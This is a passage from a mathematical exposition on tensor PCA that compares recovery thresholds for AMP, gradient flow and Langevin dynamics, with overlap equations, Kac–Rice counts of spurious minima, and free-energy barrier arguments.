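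For later steps the argument is an extrapolation, because state evolution describes a fixed number of iterations at a fixed $\lambda$ as $N$ goes to infinity, whereas here $\lambda$ grows and the initial overlap vanishes in the limit. For constant $\lambda$, Montanari and Richard state a theorem that, without side information, the iterates remain essentially orthogonal to the spike for any fixed number of steps. The scale $N^{(k-2)/2}$ for AMP is a prediction. For power iteration, Das and Schramm report proofs of success at that scale. For gradient flow, Ben Arous and colleagues proved success for any exponent above $(k-2)/2$, but the failure of a random start below it remains a conjecture.

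Lesieur and colleagues took it as a working hypothesis that AMP has the lowest error of all known polynomial-time algorithms. This cannot be right for a spike of mean zero and a growing $\lambda$, because unfolding succeeds with far less signal. They also show that AMP succeeds at a constant $\lambda$ if the entries of the spike have a known mean $\mu\neq0$, because the all-ones vector then already has some overlap with the spike. The required constant grows like $\mu^{-(k-2)}$ as $\mu$ shrinks. Setting $\mu=N^{-1/2}$, the size of a chance overlap, gives $N^{(k-2)/2}$ again. The obstacle for AMP is thus the starting point. The same holds in the simplified picture of Langevin dynamics that Das and Schramm sketch in the second part of their work, where the initial overlap also has to exceed about $\lambda^{-1/(k-2)}$. Across the two parts, they prove that local dynamics can reach the polynomial-time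 threshold if the dynamics average along their own path to find a better start.

The table below gives the scales for $N=10{,}000$ without constants, which matter at this size. The exact information-theoretic thresholds are $\lambda=1.21$ for $k=3$ and 1.41 for $k=4$. Unfolding a symmetrised tensor should start to work near $\lambda=4.9$ for $k=3$ (by the conjectured constant) and near 29 for $k=4$.

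| Method | Scale of $\lambda$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, however slow | $1$ | 1 | 1 | Proved, with the exact constant |
| Best known polynomial-time methods | $N^{(k-2)/4}$ | 10 | 100 | Success proved; failure of all fast methods below it conjectured |
| AMP from a random start | $N^{(k-2)/2}$ | 100 | 10,000 | Predicted |
| Gradient flow from a random start | $N^{(k-2)/2}$ | 100 | 10,000 | Success proved for any larger exponent; failure below it conjectured |

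## Predicting recovery for a pure tensor: following the overlap

Predicting whether gradient flow will find the spike mostly requires tracking one number, the overlap $m$, rather than all $N$ coordinates. Near the equator, the overlap follows an almost self-contained equation with a steady pull from the signal and a small random push from the noise. When $\lambda$ is well above $N^{(k-2)/2}$, the pull outweighs the push from a typical random start.

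### The equation for the overlap

Along the flow $dx/dt = -\nabla H$, the overlap changes at the rate $-\nabla m\cdot\nabla H$. On the sphere of radius $\sqrt N$, the gradient of $m$ is $(v - m\,x/\sqrt N)/\sqrt N$, and its squared length is $(1-m^2)/N$. Inserting $H = H_0 - N\lambda m^k$ gives

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = k\lambda m^{k-1}(1-m^2) + g(x), \qquad g(x) = -\frac{v\cdot\nabla H_0(x)}{\sqrt N}.$$

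The first term is the signal drift. It is tiny near the equator, because it contains $m^{k-1}$, and it vanishes at the spike, where the overlap is at its maximum. The second term is the noise push, the part of the noise gradient that points along $v$. It depends on the whole position $x$, not just on the overlap $m$, so the equation is not closed.

At a point chosen independently of the noise, $g$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $k(1-m^2)/N$. Near the equator its typical size is therefore $\sqrt{k/N}$, which is 0.017 for $k=3$ and $N=10{,}000$. It can be much larger at points chosen using the noise. For $k=3$, the largest push near the equator is the scaled top eigenvalue of a random matrix, which is $\sqrt6\approx2.45$ regardless of $N$. Most of the proof of the recovery theorem shows that the flow encounters pushes of the typical size rather than the extreme size.

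Langevin dynamics at inverse temperature $\beta$ adds two terms:

$$dm = \Big[\beta k\lambda m^{k-1}(1-m^2) + \beta g(x) - \big(1-\tfrac1N\big)m\Big]dt + \sqrt{\tfrac{2(1-m^2)}{N}}\;db_t,$$

where $b_t$ is one-dimensional Brownian motion. The last term adds random kicks that accumulate to about $\sqrt{t/N}$. The term $-m$ is an *entropic pull* towards the equator. A point that jiggles at random on a high-dimensional sphere drifts towards the equator simply because most of the surface is there, and with no landscape at all its average overlap decays like $e^{-t}$. (Das and Schramm scale time differently, and their pull is half as large.)

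The signal drift exceeds the entropic pull when $\beta k\lambda m^{k-2} > 1$. At a random start, where $m\sim N^{-1/2}$, this again requires $\lambda$ of order $N^{(k-2)/2}$, so a fixed temperature changes the constant in this threshold but not the exponent. Gradient flow has no entropic pull and no thermal noise.

### How long the escape takes

If the noise push is negligible and $m$ is still small, the equation reduces to $dm/dt = k\lambda m^{k-1}$. For $k\ge3$ and a start at $m_0>0$, separating the variables gives

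$$m(t) = m_0\left(1-\frac{t}{t_*}\right)^{-\frac{1}{k-2}}, \qquad t_* = \frac{1}{k(k-2)\,\lambda\, m_0^{\,k-2}}.$$

This formula diverges at $t_*$, but the true overlap does not, because the factor $1-m^2$ slows its growth. Even so, $t_*$ is a good estimate of when the overlap becomes large. The overlap grows very slowly at first and then abruptly. Its first doubling takes half of $t_*$ for $k=3$ and three quarters of $t_*$ for $k=4$.

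Without noise, the signal drift would let gradient flow escape from any positive overlap, however weak the signal, and a smaller $\lambda$ would only slow the escape. Any threshold for gradient flow must therefore come from the effect of the noise before the flow escapes.

Two comparisons matter here. The ratio of the signal drift to the typical push at the start is

$$\frac{k\lambda m_0^{k-1}}{\sqrt{k/N}} = \sqrt{k}\;\frac{\lambda}{N^{(k-2)/2}}\,\big(\sqrt N m_0\big)^{k-1},$$

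and the escape time is

$$t_* = \frac{1}{k(k-2)}\;\frac{N^{(k-2)/2}}{\lambda}\,\big(\sqrt N m_0\big)^{-(k-2)}.$$

At a typical start $\sqrt N m_0$ is of order one, so the ratio $\lambda/N^{(k-2)/2}$ controls both. When this ratio is large, the signal outweighs the push, and the point escapes before the noise has moved it far. Neither holds when the ratio is small.

### Two signal strengths at $N = 10{,}000$

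This example uses $k=3$ and a start with the typical overlap $m_0=0.01$. The last row of the table uses the largest possible push, 2.45, and gives roughly the overlap above which no push can stop the growth.

| | $\lambda=300$ | $\lambda=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Signal drift at the start | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| Typical noise push | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Escape time $t_*$, signal only | 0.11 | 1.67 |
| Overlap beyond the reach of any push | 0.05 | 0.20 |

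At $\lambda=300$ the signal drift is five times the typical push. For $k=3$ the signal-only equation has an exact solution even with the factor $1-m^2$ included:

$$3\lambda t = \frac1{m_0}-\frac1m+\operatorname{artanh} m-\operatorname{artanh} m_0.$$

The overlap reaches 0.02 at time 0.056, 0.1 at time 0.100, 0.5 at time 0.110 and 0.99 at time 0.113. A constant push of one standard deviation would change the escape time only to 0.105 if it helped or 0.119 if it hindered.

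Treating the noise's push as constant is reasonable over such a short time. At its initial speed, the noise moves the point about 0.19 radians in 0.11 units of time, and the pushes at two points that far apart, chosen independently of the noise, have a correlation of 0.96. Near the spike, the drift and the noise balance when $1-m^2\approx1/(k\lambda^2)$, so the final overlap is about 0.999998.

At $\lambda=20$ the signal drift is only a third of the typical push from the noise. If the push points away from the spike, the overlap immediately falls, unless it starts at about 0.017 or more. If the push points towards the spike and stayed constant, the overlap would escape at about time 1. But by then the noise could have moved the point a distance of 1.7 times the radius, and there is no reason for the push to persist that long. The outcome depends on the noise landscape, and the expected result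 is a stall. Tensor unfolding should still succeed on the same data.

### The theorem

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the comparison gives the right answer on the favourable side. Fix $k>2$, let $\lambda = N^\alpha$ with

$$\alpha > \frac{k-2}{2},$$

and choose any $\varepsilon>0$. Then there is a time $T_0$, independent of $N$, such that for every $T\ge T_0$ the following holds with probability one over the noise. As $N\to\infty$, the fraction of starting points in the hemisphere $m>0$ from which gradient flow keeps its overlap at or above $1-\varepsilon$ throughout $[T_0,T]$ tends to one. The same holds for Langevin dynamics at any fixed inverse temperature $\beta>0$, with the success probability averaged over the starting points. For gradient flow the proof gives slightly more, namely that the overlap stays above $1-\varepsilon$ at all times after $T_0$.

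The theorem also holds when $H_0$ is any isotropic Gaussian landscape with covariance $N\xi(x\cdot y/N)$, for a fixed function $\xi$. Tensor PCA is the case $\xi(t)=t^k$. The exponent depends only on how flat the signal is at the equator, so a signal $m^3$ has exponent $1/2$ in the noise of an order-4 tensor, just as in that of an order-3 tensor.

The statement is asymptotic and gives no success probability for a particular $N$. At $N=10{,}000$, $\lambda=300$ equals $N^{0.62}$, which is above $N^{1/2}$, and $\lambda=20$ equals $N^{0.33}$, which is below it. But one value of $N$ does not determine how $\lambda$ scales with $N$, and for a single data set the ratio of drift to push is the better guide.

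For odd $k$ the theorem leaves out the starts with negative overlap, which Ben Arous and colleagues, in *Langevin dynamics for high-dimensional optimization*, again describe as trapped near the equator. The overlap equation suggests that this is too pessimistic. Once the signal has raised a negative overlap close to zero, a favourable noise push can carry it across. With a constant push of typical size, the crossing takes a time of order

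$$\left(\frac{N^{(k-2)/2}}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(k-1)},$$

which also tends to zero above the threshold. This is a heuristic, and at moderate $N$ it is a weak one. In the example with $\lambda=300$, a start at $-0.01$ would need about 0.7 units of time, long enough for the push to change sign. Running the flow from both $x$ and $-x$ remains the safe choice.

### Why the noise push stays small

The easy part of the proof uses only a constant bound on the push over the whole sphere. Once $\lambda m^{k-1}$ exceeds a large enough constant, the signal drift outweighs the push at every point, and the flow reaches an overlap of $1-\varepsilon$ in order-one time. The overlap at which this begins is of order $\lambda^{-1/(k-1)}$, and Das and Schramm call it the critical correlation. In the example with $\lambda=300$ it is about 0.05, and the flow takes 0.09 of its 0.11 time units to reach it.

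If the worst-case bound also had to cover the start, $\lambda N^{-(k-1)/2}$ would have to be of order one, which means $\alpha\ge(k-1)/2$, or $\lambda\approx8{,}200$ in the example. The whole improvement, a factor of $\sqrt N$ in $\lambda$, comes from the starting point being independent of the noise. But this independence disappears as soon as the flow moves, because its position then depends on the noise.

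Ben Arous and colleagues handle this by comparing the real path with the path the flow would take from the same start without a signal. They place two conditions on the distribution of starting points.

*Condition 1 at level $n$* requires that, for every $\delta>0$ and nearly all starts, the overlap along the noise-only path and its first $n-1$ time derivatives are at most $N^{-1/2+\delta}$ in absolute value at time zero. This means the noise has no unusual tendency to move the point towards or away from the spike.

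*Condition 2* requires the starting overlap $m$ to be positive and not much smaller than $N^{-1/2}$. Precisely, the fraction of starts with $\sqrt N m<\varepsilon$ must tend to zero as $N\to\infty$ first and then $\varepsilon\to0$.

Neither condition involves $\lambda$ or the exponent $k$ of the signal. Under both, recovery follows for every $\alpha$ above

$$\alpha_c(n) = \frac{k-1}{2}-\frac{n-1}{2n} = \frac{k-2}{2}+\frac1{2n}.$$

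A short calculation shows where this ladder of thresholds comes from. Write $\gamma = \alpha-(k-2)/2$ for the margin above the final threshold.

1. Suppose that the push stays below half the signal drift. The overlap then lies between two solutions of the signal-only equation with slightly different constants, and the escape takes a time of about $N^{-\gamma}$.
2. The push is the first derivative of the noise-only overlap. Level $n$ therefore controls the push and its first $n-2$ derivatives at time zero, and a Taylor expansion leaves an error of order $t^{n-1}$. Over the escape time this is $N^{-(n-1)\gamma}$.
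3. The signal drift starts at $\lambda N^{-(k-1)/2} = N^{\gamma-1/2}$. The error is smaller than this when $(n-1)\gamma > \tfrac12-\gamma$, that is, when $\gamma>1/(2n)$.

For $k=3$, the thresholds at the first four levels are 1, 3/4, 2/3 and 5/8, and they fall towards 1/2. With $N=10{,}000$, the corresponding scales of $\lambda$ are 10,000, 1,000, 464 and 316, with a limit of 100. Level 1 holds for any start with an overlap of order $N^{-1/2}$, even one chosen after seeing the noise. An early version of the 2020 paper by Ben Arous and colleagues checked level 4 by hand for the uniform start, so it did not reach the exponent $(k-2)/2$, which the first preprint had listed as a conjecture.

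To reach the bottom of the ladder, the proof drops the Taylor expansion and bounds the noise-only push directly at all times up to a fixed $T$. Rotating the starting point and the noise landscape together rotates the noise-only path. Rotation does not change the distribution of the uniform start or the isotropic noise, so at each fixed time the direction of the noise gradient is uniformly distributed. Its component along $v$ is typically of order $N^{-1/2}$, and the probability that this component exceeds $N^{-1/2+\delta}$ is at most about $e^{-cN^{2\delta}}$ for some constant $c>0$. This probability is so small that, with high probability, the bound holds at polynomially many grid times at once. The direction hardly changes between neighbouring grid times, because the curvature of the noise landscape is bounded and the gradient cannot shrink faster than exponentially.

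The signal moves the real path away from the noise-only path, and this displacement changes the push by at most a constant times $m$. The signal drift is larger than this change by a factor of order $\lambda m^{k-2}$, which is about $N^\gamma$ at the start and grows from there. The assumption in step 1 therefore holds until the overlap reaches the critical value, after which the argument uses the worst-case bound.

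The proof requires a typical start. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that for any large enough constant $\lambda$, Langevin dynamics finds the spike from certain exceptional points on the equator, because the noise there pushes toward the spike with order-one strength. They call these points equatorial passes, and nobody can identify one without already knowing $v$.

### The signal's curvature at the equator

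The noise alone creates exponentially many critical points, and this ruggedness of the landscape could explain why gradient flow needs a large signal. To separate this effect from that of a weak signal, Ben Arous and colleagues keep the noise unchanged and let the signal be $N\lambda m^k$ for any real $k\ge1$. No tensor produces a signal such as $m^{1.5}$, but the overlap equation still applies.

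What changes with $k$ is the curvature of the signal term. In the direction of the spike, its second derivative has magnitude

$$\lambda k(k-1)\,m^{k-2}.$$

At the typical overlap $N^{-1/2}$ and with $\lambda$ constant, this grows with $N$ if $k<2$, stays constant if $k=2$, and vanishes if $k>2$. For $k>2$, it stops vanishing exactly when $\lambda$ reaches order $N^{(k-2)/2}$.

In the example with $k=3$, the signal's curvature at the start is 18 for $\lambda=300$ and 1.2 for $\lambda=20$. The curvatures of the noise landscape at a random point range from about $-4.9$ to $4.9$, so only the stronger signal's curvature lies outside the noise range.

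For $1<k<2$ the signal-only equation has the solution

$$m(t)=\big(m_0^{\,2-k}+k(2-k)\lambda t\big)^{1/(2-k)},$$

and the starting overlap hardly matters. With $k=1.5$ and $\lambda=4$, the overlap grows from 0.01 to 0.25 in 0.133 units of time. Starting from 0.0001 takes 0.163 units. For $k=3$, by contrast, a start with a hundredth of the overlap takes a hundred times as long.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that for $k<2$ a sufficiently large constant $\lambda$ gives weak recovery in order-one time from a uniform start in the correct hemisphere. Strong recovery should again not be expected at constant $\lambda$. The noise landscape has the same exponentially many critical points as before, so their number alone cannot explain why the flow fails for $k\ge3$. Local minima may still eventually stop the flow when the curvature of the signal is too weak to remove them from the equator.

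### The matrix case, $k=2$

At $k=2$ the signal-only equation is $dm/dt=2\lambda m(1-m^2)$, and a small overlap grows exponentially, like $m_0e^{2\lambda t}$. The solution that Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Rank-one matrix estimation*, give for the noiseless case becomes, in the present units,

$$m(t)=\frac{m_0}{\sqrt{m_0^2+(1-m_0^2)\,e^{-4\lambda t}}}.$$

Starting from $m_0=N^{-1/2}$, the overlap becomes large after a time of about $\log N/(4\lambda)$. A constant $\lambda$ is enough, but the time is no longer bounded as $N$ grows. At a random start, the ratio of signal drift to typical push is $\sqrt2\,\lambda$, which does not depend on $N$ and equals one exactly at the BBP point, $\lambda=1/\sqrt2$.

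Bodin and Macris also solved the noisy case exactly, for a starting overlap that stays fixed as $N$ grows. Their signal-to-noise parameter equals $2\lambda^2$ here. Above the transition, the overlap tends to $\sqrt{1-1/(2\lambda^2)}$ in absolute value and keeps the sign it started with. From a start at 0.5, the overlap can rise above its limit and then fall back, so stopping early would give a better estimate. An overlap that starts at exactly zero stays there. The overlap of a random start tends to zero as $N$ grows, so their formula, which covers times of order one, does not describe its escape from near zero.

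Recent work fills in the longer time scale. The theorem for tensors leaves out $k=2$, and results of the same type for matrices required a signal that grew like some small power $N^\delta$. Gheissari, Grant and Yu (2026), in *Mixing times of Langevin dynamics for spiked matrix models*, removed this growth for Langevin dynamics. They follow the overlap with the top eigenvector of the data matrix instead of the overlap with the spike. In their units, and with the temperature set to zero, this overlap obeys

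$$\frac{dm}{dt}=(\mu_1-h)\,m,$$

where $\mu_1$ is the top eigenvalue and $h$ is the average of all the eigenvalues, weighted by the squared overlaps of the current point with their eigenvectors. There is no separate noise push. For a matrix the force from the noise is linear in $x$, just like the force from the signal, and the eigenvectors absorb both. For $k\ge3$ no such change of coordinates exists.

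Since $h\le\mu_1m^2+\mu_2(1-m^2)$, where $\mu_2$ is the second eigenvalue, the growth rate is at least $(\mu_1-\mu_2)(1-m^2)$. The gap $\mu_1-\mu_2$ stays positive for every constant $\lambda>1/\sqrt2$, so gradient flow from a random start reaches a large overlap in a time of order $\log N$.

At positive temperature, Gheissari and colleagues prove that Langevin dynamics from a uniform start reaches equilibrium in a time of order $\log N$ if the temperature is below its critical value and $\lambda$ is a large enough constant. At a ninth of the critical temperature, for example, any $\lambda>2.83$ suffices. They also show that escape from the equator takes at least order $\log N$. Reaching equilibrium from the worst starting points takes exponentially long, but only because the process must cross between the neighbourhoods of the top eigenvector and its negative, so the delay does not affect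 recovery up to sign.

For a matrix with $N=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=2$, the signal alone would raise the overlap from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 1.0 unit of time. With noise, the eigenvalue-gap bound guarantees the same growth in overlap with the top eigenvector within about 2.4 units. For an order-3 tensor at the same $\lambda$, the signal-only escape time is 17 units, and the noise at the start is typically 29 times as strong as the signal drift.

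## Why it stalls when the signal is weaker: spurious minima, entropy and what is proved

The recovery theorem covers signals above the scale $N^{(k-2)/2}$. For weaker signals, theorists have two explanations of why gradient flow and its relatives should fail. According to one, the noise creates an enormous number of local minima near the equator, and the flow ends in one of them. The other appeals to *entropy*, here the large volume of the sphere near the equator. Almost every starting point lies in this region, where the signal is nearly flat, so nothing draws the point away. Both explanations lead to the exponent $(k-2)/2$, so we cannot use it to tell which is right. We can instead test them by removing the noise, and the answer is different for Langevin dynamics and for gradient flow.

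### Counting the places where the flow can stop

The *Kac–Rice formula* gives the average number of critical points of a random function. In one dimension, it starts from an identity for a smooth function $f$:

$$\#\{x : f'(x)=0\} = \int |f''(x)|\;\delta(f'(x))\,dx.$$

The delta function picks out the places where the slope vanishes. A slope that changes quickly spends little length near zero, and the factor $|f''|$ compensates for this, so that every critical point counts exactly once. On the sphere, the gradient replaces the slope, and the determinant of the Hessian replaces $f''$. Averaging over the noise gives

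$$\mathbb{E}[\#\text{critical points}] = \int p_x(0)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|\det \nabla^2 H(x)|\;\Big|\;\nabla H(x)=0\Big]\,dx,$$

where $p_x(0)$ is the probability density of the gradient at the value zero. To count only minima, one includes a factor that is 1 when all the curvatures are positive and 0 otherwise.

For the spiked tensor the right-hand side is tractable, because everything in it is Gaussian and depends on $x$ only through the overlap. Write $u=-H(x)/N$ for the depth of the point per dimension. At overlap $m$ and depth $u$, the Hessian has the same distribution as

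$$\sqrt{k(k-1)}\;G + k u\, I - \lambda k(k-1)m^{k-2}(1-m^2)\,ee^\top.$$

Here $G$ is a symmetric Gaussian matrix whose eigenvalues fill the interval from $-2$ to $2$, and $e$ is the unit tangent vector pointing towards the spike. Greater depth raises all the curvatures together, while the signal lowers the curvature only along $e$.

Ben Arous and colleagues carried out the calculation in *The landscape of the spiked tensor model*. For fixed $\lambda$, they proved that the average number of critical points with overlap near $m$ and depth near $u$ grows like $e^{N S(m,u)}$. In the present units,

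$$S(m,u) = \tfrac12\log(k-1)+\tfrac12+\tfrac12\log(1-m^2)-\tfrac{k}{2}\lambda^2m^{2k-2}(1-m^2)-\tfrac12(u-\lambda m^k)^2+\Phi\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{k-1}}\,u\Big),$$

with $\Phi(t)=t^2/4-\tfrac12$ for $|t|\le2$ and slower growth beyond. The exponent $S$ is the *complexity*. Its term $\tfrac12\log(1-m^2)$ measures how little of the sphere has overlap $m$. The next term is the price of a noise gradient that exactly cancels the pull of the signal, and the squared term is the price of noise that produces the depth $u$. $\Phi$ comes from the determinant.

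At $m=0$ the signal strength drops out of the formula. The complexity there is largest at $u=0$, where it equals $\tfrac12\log(k-1)$, or 0.347 for $k=3$. With $N=10{,}000$ that amounts to about $10^{1505}$ critical points, but nearly all of them are saddles. A minimum needs a depth large enough to lift the whole band of curvatures above zero, which means

$$u \ge 2\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}}.$$

For $k=3$ this is $u\ge1.633$. The complexity at that depth is $\tfrac12\log(k-1)-(k-2)/k$, which is only 0.0132 for $k=3$ and 0.0493 for $k=4$. For $k=3$ it falls to zero at $u=1.657$, the depth of the deepest minimum of the noise. So the spurious minima on the equator of an order-3 tensor all have a loss between $-1.657N$ and $-1.633N$. They are most numerous at the top of this range, where they are called *threshold minima* and their lowest curvatures just touch zero.

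For $N=10{,}000$, a complexity of 0.0132 means roughly $10^{57}$ minima. For $N=100$, $e^{0.0132N}$ is less than 4, so a small simulation with $k=3$ may show little of the ruggedness the theory describes. At such sizes the factors in front of the exponential also matter, and *Sharp complexity asymptotics and topological trivialization* (2021) derives them for the average count.

### The band of spurious minima

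Away from the equator, the signal removes critical points in two ways, and each has its own scale.

The pull of the signal grows like $\lambda m^{k-1}$, and at a critical point the noise has to cancel it. Once $\lambda m^{k-1}$ exceeds a constant, this cancellation is too unlikely to occur even among exponentially many candidates. All critical points except those close to the spike therefore have overlap at most of order $\lambda^{-1/(k-1)}$. Beyond this overlap, the signal outweighs the noise push at every point, as in the recovery proof.

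Minima also have to withstand the downward curvature of the signal, which grows like $\lambda m^{k-2}$. For large $\lambda$ this is the stricter condition. Ben Arous and colleagues find that all local minima either lie very close to the spike or have an overlap of at most order

$$\lambda^{-1/(k-2)}.$$

The constant follows from their formulas. Let $\theta=\sqrt{k(k-1)}\,\lambda m^{k-2}$ be the curvature of the signal at small $m$, relative to that of the noise. When $\theta$ passes 1, the Hessian undergoes a BBP transition in which one eigenvalue leaves the bulk. A typical critical point at the threshold depth then becomes a saddle with a descent direction towards the spike. Some minima survive beyond $\theta=1$ because there are exponentially many critical points and a few have atypical Hessians. For $k=3$ no minima remain beyond $\theta\approx1.48$, so the band of minima ends at an overlap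 of about $0.60/\lambda$. For $k=4$ it ends at about $0.72/\sqrt{\lambda}$.

A random start has an overlap of order $N^{-1/2}$. It lies outside the band when $N^{-1/2}$ exceeds $\lambda^{-1/(k-2)}$, that is, when

$$\lambda > N^{(k-2)/2}$$

up to a constant. With $k=3$ and $N=10{,}000$, the typical overlap of 0.01 sits exactly on the edge of the band at $\lambda\approx60$. This is close to the value of 58 at which AMP should begin to work from such a start. For $k=4$ the edge reaches 0.01 at $\lambda\approx5{,}100$.

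| $\lambda$ ($k=3$, $N=10{,}000$) | Edge of the band | Starts with positive overlap that lie inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.030 | 99.7% |
| 60 | 0.010 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.006 | 45% |
| 300 | 0.002 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 5% |

The percentages are not failure rates, because the push from the noise can carry a point out of the band or into it, and a point inside the band need not be near a minimum. The calculation also takes a complexity that Ben Arous and colleagues derived for fixed $\lambda$ as $N\to\infty$ and applies it to a $\lambda$ that grows with $N$. They call their own step from the band to the exponent $(k-2)/2$ heuristic.

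For odd $k$, the band is wider at negative overlap. There the curvature of the signal has the opposite sign, which makes minima more stable, and by the complexity formula they can extend to the wider scale $\lambda^{-1/(k-1)}$. For $k=3$ the edge is at about $-0.31/\sqrt\lambda$, or $-0.018$ at $\lambda=300$, and most starts with negative overlap fall inside it at $N=10{,}000$. This is another reason to run the flow from both $x$ and $-x$.

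### Average counts and typical counts

When a quantity can be exponentially large, its average over noise tensors can be far from its typical value. Suppose one tensor in $e^{0.01N}$ has $e^{0.05N}$ minima at a certain overlap, and all the others have none there. The average is $e^{0.04N}$, although a typical tensor has no such minimum.

The average number of minima can be far above the typical number, but not far below it. If the average number in some region is exponentially small, then the probability of finding even one there is also exponentially small. So for fixed $\lambda$, nearly every data set has no minima between the band and the neighbourhood of the spike. But the average alone cannot establish that a typical data set has many minima inside the band. Subag proved that average and typical counts agree for pure noise, but that proof does not cover a tensor with a spike.

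*Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models* (Ros, Ben Arous and colleagues, 2018) computes the typical number of critical points by averaging the logarithm of the count instead of the count itself. It applies the Kac–Rice formula to $n$ critical points at once, which gives the average of the $n$-th power of the count, and then continues the result from whole numbers $n$ to $n\to0$, where $(a^n-1)/n$ tends to $\log a$. This continuation is not rigorous, and the calculation also assumes that all pairs among the $n$ points have the same overlap.

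With a spike present, the two counts differ at the exponential scale, but the main conclusion still holds. For every finite $\lambda$ and $k\ge3$, the most numerous minima lie on the equator and are the threshold minima of the pure noise. The signal is flat at overlap zero, so the critical points there are the same as without a spike. As $\lambda$ grows, the band shrinks around the equator but never disappears.

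Ros and colleagues count minima only at depths where a typical critical point is a minimum. Under this stricter rule, the edge of the band for $k=3$ is at about $0.48/\lambda$ instead of $0.60/\lambda$, but the exponent is the same.

Ros and colleagues also find that the region around the spike is smooth for the pure order-3 tensor. The minimum that appears near the spike at $\lambda_s=1.15$ splits off from the band as an isolated point, and it never has many other minima around it. Its overlap satisfies the same equation as the larger fixed point of AMP. By contrast, when the signal is cubic and the noise is an order-4 tensor, the deepest minimum already has a sizeable overlap at $\lambda=1.06$, but many others surround it until $\lambda=1.41$. In the pure model the traps lie near the equator, and they expect that a flow starting with enough overlap will reach the deepest minimum in order-one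 time.

From a random start, they expect the dynamics to remain near the threshold minima for any $\lambda$ that does not grow with $N$. They base this on a physical argument about where the minima are. Even a correct count of the typical number of minima would not determine which ones the flow reaches, because their basins of attraction could be small. For signals that grow with $N$ but stay below $N^{(k-2)/2}$, the argument from roughness relies on the shrinking band.

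### Entropy as a barrier

The other explanation is entropy, and it does not involve minima. Langevin dynamics at inverse temperature $\beta$ has an equilibrium distribution, the *Gibbs measure*, whose density is proportional to $e^{-\beta H(x)}$. This density is higher where the loss is lower, but a region can also have a large probability just because it is large.

Consider the rescaled overlap $s=\sqrt N\,m$, which is of order one at a random start, and leave out the noise for the moment. Close to the equator, the share of the sphere near $s$ is proportional to $e^{-s^2/2}$, and the signal contributes a factor $e^{\beta N\lambda m^k}$. Minus the logarithm of the product is the *free energy*,

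$$F(s) = \frac{s^2}{2} - \frac{\beta\lambda}{N^{(k-2)/2}}\,s^k.$$

For $k\ge3$ the quadratic term wins at small $s$, so $F$ rises on both sides of the equator before it eventually falls towards the spike. The equator sits at the bottom of a *free-energy well*. The top of the barrier lies at

$$s_* = \left(\frac{N^{(k-2)/2}}{k\beta\lambda}\right)^{\frac{1}{k-2}}, \qquad\text{with height}\qquad \Big(\frac12-\frac1k\Big)s_*^2.$$

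The time to cross such a barrier by chance grows roughly exponentially with its height. If $\lambda=N^\alpha$ with $\alpha<(k-2)/2$, the height is a positive power of $N$, so the crossing time grows faster than any polynomial in $N$. At $\alpha=(k-2)/2$, the height is of order one and the well disappears.

For $k=3$ the height is $N/(54\beta^2\lambda^2)$. With $N=10{,}000$ and $\beta=1$, this is 185 at $\lambda=1$, which gives a waiting time near $10^{80}$. The height falls to 7.4 at $\lambda=5$ and to 0.46 at $\lambda=20$, where it is no obstacle. So the asymptotic statement can be far from what happens at a realistic size. If Langevin dynamics at this temperature stalls at $\lambda=20$ and $N=10{,}000$, the noise must be the cause.

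In *Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA*, Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the well remains when the noise is restored. For $\lambda=N^\alpha$ with $\alpha<(k-2)/2$ and small enough $\varepsilon>0$, the true Gibbs measure has a well around the equator with walls at $|s|\approx\tfrac32N^{\varepsilon}$ and a height of $N^{2\varepsilon}$. This works because the noise is isotropic. Averaged over the noise, the Gibbs measure of the noise alone is uniform, so the noise does not systematically fill or tilt the well.

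A well traps any process that starts in equilibrium inside it. Langevin dynamics leaves its equilibrium distribution unchanged, so at each moment before the process escapes, the probability that it is at the wall is at most about $e^{-h}$ for a well of height $h$. Escape therefore becomes likely only after nearly $e^{h}$ moments.

The resulting theorem assumes that the starting point is drawn from the *noise-only Gibbs measure*, which has density proportional to $e^{-\beta H_0(x)}$, restricted to positive overlap. Fix $k>2$, $\beta>0$ and $\alpha<(k-2)/2$. Then there is a constant $c>0$ such that, for all small enough $\varepsilon$, Langevin dynamics at the same $\beta$ has probability at most about $e^{-cN^{2\varepsilon}}$ of reaching an overlap of $2N^{-1/2+\varepsilon}$ before time $e^{cN^{\varepsilon}}$. With high probability, then, the process stays near the equator for a *stretched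 exponential* time, which grows like the exponential of a power of $N$ and hence faster than any polynomial.

Ben Arous and colleagues also prove that, for noise of even order and sufficiently small $\beta$, Langevin dynamics recovers the spike from the same kind of start whenever $\alpha>(k-2)/2$, so the exponent $(k-2)/2$ is exact for those starts.

### Removing the noise

Ben Arous and colleagues see the weakness of the signal near the equator as the main obstacle, and the complexity of the landscape as a less important one. *The landscape of the spiked tensor model* calls the uninformative optima the likely cause of failure, and Ros and colleagues describe the equator as a trap made of bad minima. Gérard Ben Arous is an author of all three papers, so these are not the views of rival groups, but the two explanations make different predictions without noise.

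Without noise in the tensor, there are no spurious minima at positive overlap. Langevin dynamics still fails when the signal is below $N^{(k-2)/2}$ because the free-energy well remains, and Ben Arous and colleagues give this as their main heuristic for the threshold. Langevin dynamics at positive temperature can therefore fail even without a rough landscape.

Gradient flow, by contrast, escapes from any positive overlap once the noise is gone. From a typical start, the escape time $t_*$ is of order $N^{(k-2)/2}/\lambda$, which is polynomial in $N$. These results are derived from the overlap equation and are not published theorems. For $k=3$, $N=10{,}000$ and $\lambda=1$, $t_*$ is 33 units of time, compared with about $10^{80}$ for Langevin dynamics at $\beta=1$. For $k=4$, with the same $N$ and $\lambda$, it is 1,250 units.

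So entropy alone cannot stop gradient flow. The large volume near the equator explains why a random start has such a small overlap with the hidden vector, but it does not affect the motion of a process without thermal noise. If gradient flow fails for good below the threshold, it must be trapped by the landscape that the tensor's noise creates. Ben Arous and colleagues remark that the dynamics would fail even with a pure signal, but they restrict this remark to finite $\beta$.

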